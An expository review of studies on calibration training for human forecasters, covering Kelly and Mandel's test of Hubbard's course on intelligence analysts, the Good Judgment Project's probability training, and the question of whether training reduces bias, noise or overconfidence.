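Kelly and Mandel tested Hubbard's course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts, who had five years' experience on average. One of the organisations they recruited from had already used the course and wanted to know whether it worked. The Canadian government paid the normal price for the licences, and neither researcher had financial ties to Hubbard's firm.

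Before the course, each analyst answered 20 true/false questions about which of two urban areas had more people and gave 90% ranges for the populations of 20 urban areas. After the course, they answered 20 new questions of each kind. Kelly and Mandel had used an earlier experiment to match the two sets of questions for difficulty and how familiar the places were.

The course itself used general-knowledge questions on many subjects. Trainees learned to answer them in four steps:

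1. Make a first estimate. For a range, start extremely wide.
2. Apply the equivalent bet. For a range, do this for each end separately, treating it as a claim with 95% confidence.
3. Do a premortem and adjust the answer.
4. Make any further adjustment that the feedback on earlier tests recommends.

Trainees start with a wide range because most people who start with a narrow one would rather spin the wheel than bet on their range, but then don't widen it enough. The instructors also told trainees that scoring below 14 out of 20 on ranges probably meant they were overconfident, and that calibrated people usually score between 17 and 19.

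Kelly and Mandel state how many true/false answers were correct before and after the course. They show the other results for each task only in a graph, but their overall averages and test statistics imply roughly these values:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 90% ranges that contained the true value | about 38% | about 74% |
| True/false answers that were correct | 80% | 76% |
| Mean confidence in true/false answers | about 70% | about 62% |
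| Bias on true/false answers (percentage points) | about −10 | about −14 |

Miscalibration on the ranges (the absolute size of each analyst's bias) fell by slightly more than one standard deviation of the individual changes (d = 1.05). But a hit rate of 74% is about 15 out of 20, still short of the 17 to 19 that the course describes as typical of calibrated people.

On the true/false questions, the analysts were underconfident before the course and more so after it (d = 0.37 for bias, p = 0.003). The rise in miscalibration on these questions was not statistically reliable (p = 0.076). Their confidence fell by about eight points, but the change in bias was smaller because their accuracy also fell by about four points, perhaps by chance.

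### Did the analysts only learn to be less confident?

Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course lowered the analysts' confidence without making them better at judging what they knew. Suppose an analyst is right 80% of the time but gives 70% as her confidence. If the course improved her sense of what she knows, she should move up towards 80%. If it only taught her to be less confident, she might say 60%. Her underconfidence would double, and her Brier score would worsen from 0.17 to 0.20 on the 0 to 1 scale. The same ten-point drop would help a colleague who says 90% but is right only 70% of the time, improving his score from 0.25 to 0.22.

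The average analyst's true/false answers moved in the same direction as hers. The course would have looked very effective if it had been tested only with ranges, and harmful if it had been tested only with true/false questions. Kelly and Mandel had expected the analysts to be overconfident on both tasks, so they did not plan this contrast.

The content of the course also makes a downward shift likely. In a premortem, trainees give only reasons why an answer is wrong. The instructors also repeatedly told trainees that most people are overconfident, and their tables showed two degrees of overconfidence but only one of underconfidence. So the fault may lie with this course rather than with calibration training in general. Kelly and Mandel suggest a course that warned equally against both errors might do better.

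They also argue that better self-monitoring should have helped the same people on both tasks, but the gains were uncorrelated (r = −0.06 for miscalibration). This argument is weaker, because the result counts just as much against a general habit of lowering confidence. If the course had taught some analysts that habit, those who lowered their confidence most on ranges should also have lowered it most on true/false questions, but the changes in bias were uncorrelated too (r = −0.10).

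Noise may also be part of the explanation. Someone who knows 80% of the answers in the long run will score 70% or less, or 90% or more, on about two-fifths of 20-question tests. Subtracting one such score from another therefore measures improvement poorly, which would hide a modest correlation. Li (2024) found that even different measures of precision correlate with each other less than they should.

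The analysts' results could reflect two narrower lessons rather than a general habit. For ranges, they may have learned to start very wide. If people already know that they are uncertain, as Soll and colleagues found, that is what they need. For true/false questions, the analysts may have learned a level of confidence that suited the course's questions and then used it on city questions that were easier for them. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees were similarly insensitive to difficulty. Kelly and Mandel propose training people on hard or easy questions and then testing them on both, which would help to show whether they learned a general habit.

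The analysts' ranges also showed a lack of sensitivity. After the course, their ranges were slightly narrower for places they knew better, as they should have been, but were also slightly more likely to miss (the average correlation between familiarity and hits was −0.14). The analysts seem to have trusted their familiarity with a place a little too much. Kelly and Mandel collected familiarity ratings only after the course, so the analysts may have been just as bad at this, or worse, before it.

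The lack of a control group matters more for the true/false result than for the ranges. Practice alone is unlikely to have doubled the hit rate of the ranges, but a four-point change in bias could come from small differences between the two tests. Practice doesn't always lower confidence, since the group without feedback in Niu and Harvey's first experiment became more overconfident as it went on. The median analyst took the second test one day after finishing the course, so we can't tell whether either change lasted. All the test questions were about urban populations, and the analysts might have reacted differently to questions in their own field, where earlier research had found Canadian intelligence forecasts to be underconfident.

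The measure of miscalibration also can't support the whole conclusion, because it doesn't measure resolution, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. An analyst could have lowered her confidence too far overall while getting better at this. The true/false results are good evidence only that the course didn't correct underconfidence.

A hit rate ignores how wide the ranges are. One participant repeatedly gave city populations well above 10 billion, more than the world's population. Such answers can raise a hit rate, whereas the interval score would penalise them heavily, though leaving this person out did not change the overall findings. The analysts' ranges clearly missed less often after the course, but whether they became more useful depends on how much wider they had to be. Kelly and Mandel's data are public, so other researchers could check this by calculating the interval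 scores.

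## Do the gains last and carry over to real forecasts?

Kelly and Mandel tested their analysts on city populations, typically a day after the course. An employer would rather know how trained people do months later, on events that haven't happened yet. Most of the evidence on this comes from the Good Judgment Project, which ran experiments on its volunteers while competing in a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored the tournament. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) report in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* that IARPA stopped funding the other four groups after two years because the project did so well.

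### How the project tested training

In the first year, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to receive probability training, scenario training or no training. Scenario training taught people to imagine a wider range of futures. Each kind of training took about 45 minutes. Some volunteers worked alone, some worked alone but could see others' forecasts, and some worked in teams. In the second year, the researchers dropped scenario training and compared probability training with no training.

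IARPA chose the questions, such as whether Serbia would become an official candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and people could change their forecasts at any time. Volunteers who answered at least 25 questions received $150 in the first year and $250 in the second, regardless of accuracy, but leaderboards showed who had the best Brier scores.

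Unlike the test of Hubbard's course, this study had a randomly assigned control group and scored people on the kind of judgment that intelligence analysts make at work.

### What did the training teach?

Moore and colleagues reprint the second year's probability training in a supplement. Its five lessons form the acronym CHAMP: comparison classes, historical trends, averaging, mathematical models and predictable biases.

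The lesson on comparison classes asks whether the Saudi monarchy will survive until the following March. Someone who knows nothing about Saudi Arabia shouldn't say 50%, because it's easy to find out how often long-lived autocracies survive another year. The module supposes that this base rate is 90%. It then adds the news that the king is ill. If he has a 25% chance of dying, and the regime has a 20% chance of collapsing if he dies and a 10% chance if he lives, the overall chance of collapse is:

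0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.125

The monarchy's chance of survival is therefore 87.5%, so the alarming news should barely change the forecast.

The lesson on averaging uses the example of two schools of thought that imply different probabilities of Iran testing a nuclear weapon, one about 45% and the other about 10%. A forecaster with no reason to prefer either should average them and forecast 27.5%. The lesson on biases warns against both extreme forecasts and excessive caution, whereas Hubbard's course concentrated on overconfidence.

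Only the end of the module resembles ordinary calibration training. Trainees answered 30 true/false questions on general knowledge and gave their confidence in each answer. They then saw how over- or underconfident they had been overall, and how much more confident they had been when right than when wrong. This was very little practice, and 30 questions are too few to measure one person's calibration reliably.

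No group took only the quiz or only the lessons, and the lessons used examples much like the tournament questions. If the training worked, that is good evidence that a short course on forecasting can improve people's forecasts, but weak evidence that practising on quiz questions alone would have done the same.

### Did trained people forecast more accurately?

Mellers and colleagues found that training improved accuracy in both of the first two years (p < 0.001 in each). In the first year, untrained people working alone had an average Brier score of 0.44 in the first week of a question and 0.31 in the last week, on the 0 to 2 scale. People with probability training scored 0.40 and 0.29. Training still helped after the researchers adjusted for how early people made their first forecast and how often they updated it.

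In the project's later analysis of people who worked alone, probability training improved Brier scores by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7% in four successive years. (The printed fourth-year averages are better for the untrained group, but the text describes a gain for the trained group, so the two averages were probably swapped.) The training changed a little from year to year but never took more than an hour.

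In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick a box to show which lessons they had used. Using comparison classes, which involves looking up base rates, had the strongest link with accuracy, while using a political science lesson added in the third year had none. Looking up base rates is therefore the best candidate for a trial of its own, but it may not have caused the improvement, because people who take that trouble may be more careful in other ways.

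The benefit may depend on when people make their forecasts. In the second year, Mellers and colleagues found a reliable effect of training in the middle of the period a question was open, but not in the first or last week. A 2025 reanalysis of all four years, using several scoring rules designed to measure foresight, suggested that the training may not improve foresight as those rules measure it.

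### Better calibration or better resolution?

Training improved both calibration and resolution, but the effect on resolution was much clearer. For the first year, Mellers and colleagues report F = 3.16 (p = 0.04) for calibration and F = 18.50 (p < 0.001) for resolution, where F compares the differences between groups with the differences among people in the same group. These figures imply that training accounted for about 0.4% of the variation in calibration scores and about 2.3% of the variation in resolution scores.

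The second year's results were similar, with F = 3.78 for calibration and 16.23 for resolution. The researchers report p < 0.05 for calibration, but with their sample size, an F of 3.78 corresponds to a p of about 0.052. The evidence that training improved the calibration part of the Brier score is therefore marginal in both years.

People chose which questions to answer, and in the first year those with either kind of training attempted fewer than those without. Moore and colleagues give averages of about 46 for trained people working alone and 52 for untrained people. Mellers and colleagues adjusted the Brier scores for this by comparing each person with others who answered the same question. Calibration and resolution are harder to adjust because each is calculated over many questions, so part of the difference in resolution could come from the choice of questions.

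Moore and colleagues used a simpler measure. They took the outcome each forecaster thought most likely and compared the probability she gave it with how often such outcomes happened. Their data cover three years, 344 questions and almost 500,000 forecasts.

| | Mean confidence | Hit rate | Overconfidence (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
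| In a team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| In a team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Among people working alone, training cut overconfidence by more than half. Their confidence fell by 1.4 points and their hit rate rose by 0.8 points, so most of the improvement came from lower confidence.

The result for teams is less certain. The difference between 2.8 and 0.7 points was not statistically reliable after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The project also had no untrained teams in the third year, so the trained teams' figures include a year of questions that untrained teams did not answer.

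Training also did not correct the worst errors, which both trained and untrained groups made at the top of the probability scale. Across all groups, events that people called certain happened only 84% of the time, while events they gave a 95% chance happened 90% of the time.

Lower confidence can explain only a small part of the gain in accuracy. Being 4.3 points overconfident on every forecast adds about 0.002 to a person's Brier score on the 0 to 1 scale. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, put the average score of people working alone at 0.21 without training and 0.19 with it, a gain roughly ten times as large. Scenario training also improved accuracy in the first year, yet Moore and colleagues report that it had no effect on calibration or overconfidence.

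The tournament's trainees seem to have learned more than just to be less confident, which is all that Hubbard's course was suspected of teaching analysts. Lowering their confidence by the same amount everywhere would not have improved their resolution. But nearly all the groups were overconfident to begin with, so we can't tell from the tournament whether the trainees would have raised their confidence on questions where they were underconfident.

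### Did training reduce bias or noise?

Satopää and colleagues divided forecasting errors into three parts to find out what had improved. They explain the parts with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and asks for the probability of two heads. With no other information, the right answer is 25%.

A forecaster who sees the first toss will say 50% after heads and 0% after tails. Her forecasts vary because she has information. A second forecaster sees an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first. He also switches between 50% and 0%, but the changes have nothing to do with the outcome, so they are noise. A third forecaster wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time and says 36%, which is bias.

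To measure these parts, the researchers imagine that each event depends on a hidden quantity Z*, and that it happens if Z* is above zero. The forecaster bases her probability on Z, her own imperfect impression of Z*. Then:

Bias = mean of Z − mean of Z*

Information = covariance of Z and Z*

Noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z*

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. The researchers set the variance of Z* to 1, so information runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect foresight). They also recoded the tournament's questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. Bias in their model therefore means expecting too much or too little change, not the gap between confidence and accuracy.

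For people working alone, forecasting 30 days before the answer was known, they estimated:

| | Untrained | Trained | Resulting cut in the untrained group's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.8% |
| Information | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.0% |
| Noise | 0.91 | 0.70 | 6.2% |

Almost all of the gain from training came from less noise in the forecasts. Noise reduction also accounted for most of the gain in teams, where it equaled 10.0% of the untrained teams' Brier score, compared with 0.9% for bias and 1.3% for information.

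This is consistent with the finding that training reduced overconfidence, because overconfidence counts as noise in the model. Random errors push some probabilities too close to 0% or 100%, which makes a forecaster overconfident on average even if she has no tendency to exaggerate. They also cause her to give some unlikely events higher probabilities than likelier ones, so making fewer of them will improve her resolution as well as her calibration, even if she knows no more about the world.

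The results give some evidence that trainees became more consistent and not merely more cautious. Moving every forecast towards 50% would also reduce noise in this model, but the forecasts would then follow the outcomes less closely. If trainees had only done that, the estimate of information should have fallen from 0.34 to about 0.31 for a drop in noise this large. It didn't fall, but the evidence isn't strong, because a fall of that size is only just outside the margin of error.

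The tiny change in bias is surprising, given how much of the module covers base rates. The status quo changed in only about 19% of cases, and both groups expected change too often. Using base rates well should have largely corrected this. Satopää and colleagues suggest that starting from a base rate made people's forecasts steadier instead, and that training helped people turn vague hunches into numbers more consistently. They proposed both explanations after seeing the results, and they warn about hindsight. They also acknowledge that the noise in their model could include systematic errors that the model doesn't capture.

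### How long did the benefit last?

Moore and colleagues found that training reduced overconfidence about as much at the end of the nine-month forecasting year as at the beginning. This is much better evidence of a lasting gain than Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's retest, which had 15 trained people and no random assignment. Mellers and colleagues reported that only 7% of people dropped out in the first year and 3% in the second, so the benefit probably didn't persist just because the weaker trainees had left.

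But the trainees could return to the module on the website whenever they liked. On its closing page, they read that exercises of this kind often don't "stick" and that they would get regular reminders. The experiment shows what an hour of training can do with that support, and the gains may fade if an employer offers a one-day course and nothing afterwards.

Everyone also received Brier scores throughout the year, which Moore and colleagues think may have helped trainees keep what they had learned. Forecasters don't seem to have learned calibration from the scores alone, since those with three years' experience were no better calibrated than those with one. A Brier score doesn't show whether a forecaster is too confident or not confident enough. Still, a trainee who understands the score might use it to check herself in a way that an untrained person wouldn't.

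To find out, the project would have needed a trained group that never saw its scores. Such a group would also have been more like most professionals, who can't count on feedback to help them retain what they learned in training.

The project's gains in later years show that it could repeat its result, but they don't show that one training session helps for more than about nine months. Mellers and colleagues describe the benefits as lasting across two forecasting periods, and 86% of the second year's participants had also taken part in the first. Most of them stayed in the same group, and the project gave a revised version of its training at the start of each year, so returning trainees may have taken it again.

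Some people who had received scenario training in the first year moved into the untrained group in the second. If they remembered any of it, the true benefit of training was larger than the measured one.

The volunteers were also unusual. Nearly all had a university degree, they had taken about two hours of tests to take part, and most spent several hours a week on their forecasts. Even those who worked alone without training were only about 4 points overconfident, compared with an average of 9 points in a review of earlier research that Moore and colleagues cite. People who start out more overconfident have more to gain from training, but they might also be less willing to look up base rates week after week for a small payment.

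### Does quiz practice help with real events?

The closest test of whether general practice transfers to forecasting is a study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, in which 153 business students made 52 forecasts of American college football games over 11 weeks. Some used a training app that wasn't about football. The more challenging version of the training took less than 30 minutes and led to modest improvements in overconfidence, calibration and Brier scores.

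Employers would hope for this kind of transfer, from general exercises to real events in another subject. It also happened without an instructor, which counts against the idea that Martin and Mandel found no gain because nobody coached their participants. But the researchers who found this transfer call it only a proof of concept, and their method does not rule out other explanations.

They compared students by coarsened exact matching. In this method, researchers sort people into broad categories on several characteristics, such as age group and knowledge of the subject. They then compare trained and untrained people whose categories all match, and drop anyone without a match. This prevents misleading comparisons between, say, trained football fans and untrained students who never watch a game.

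Matching can only remove differences that the researcher has measured. If conscientious students are more likely to complete a demanding exercise and also think harder about their forecasts, those who complete it will do better than their matches even if the exercise taught them nothing. Random assignment deals with this problem because it balances unmeasured traits such as conscientiousness, apart from chance differences.

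The small number of games is a further problem, which neither matching nor random assignment can solve. If favourites win 70% of such games in the long run, their share of wins in a set of 52 will typically be about six percentage points higher or lower by luck. Students who had merely learned to be less confident would look better calibrated and earn better Brier scores in a season with many upsets, but the same habit could hurt them in a season with few. Repeating the study over several seasons would show whether the gain depends on one season's results.

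Hubbard also says that his course predicts later success in real forecasting, and cites at least one trial with a control group. That trial did not assign people at random, so, as in the football study, the people who took the course may already have been better forecasters.

A stronger test would randomly assign people to quiz practice, forecasting lessons, both or neither, and then score all four groups on the same real events. The Good Judgment Project had enough volunteers to do this, but it was trying to win a tournament and had little reason to give anyone only half of a course that seemed to work.
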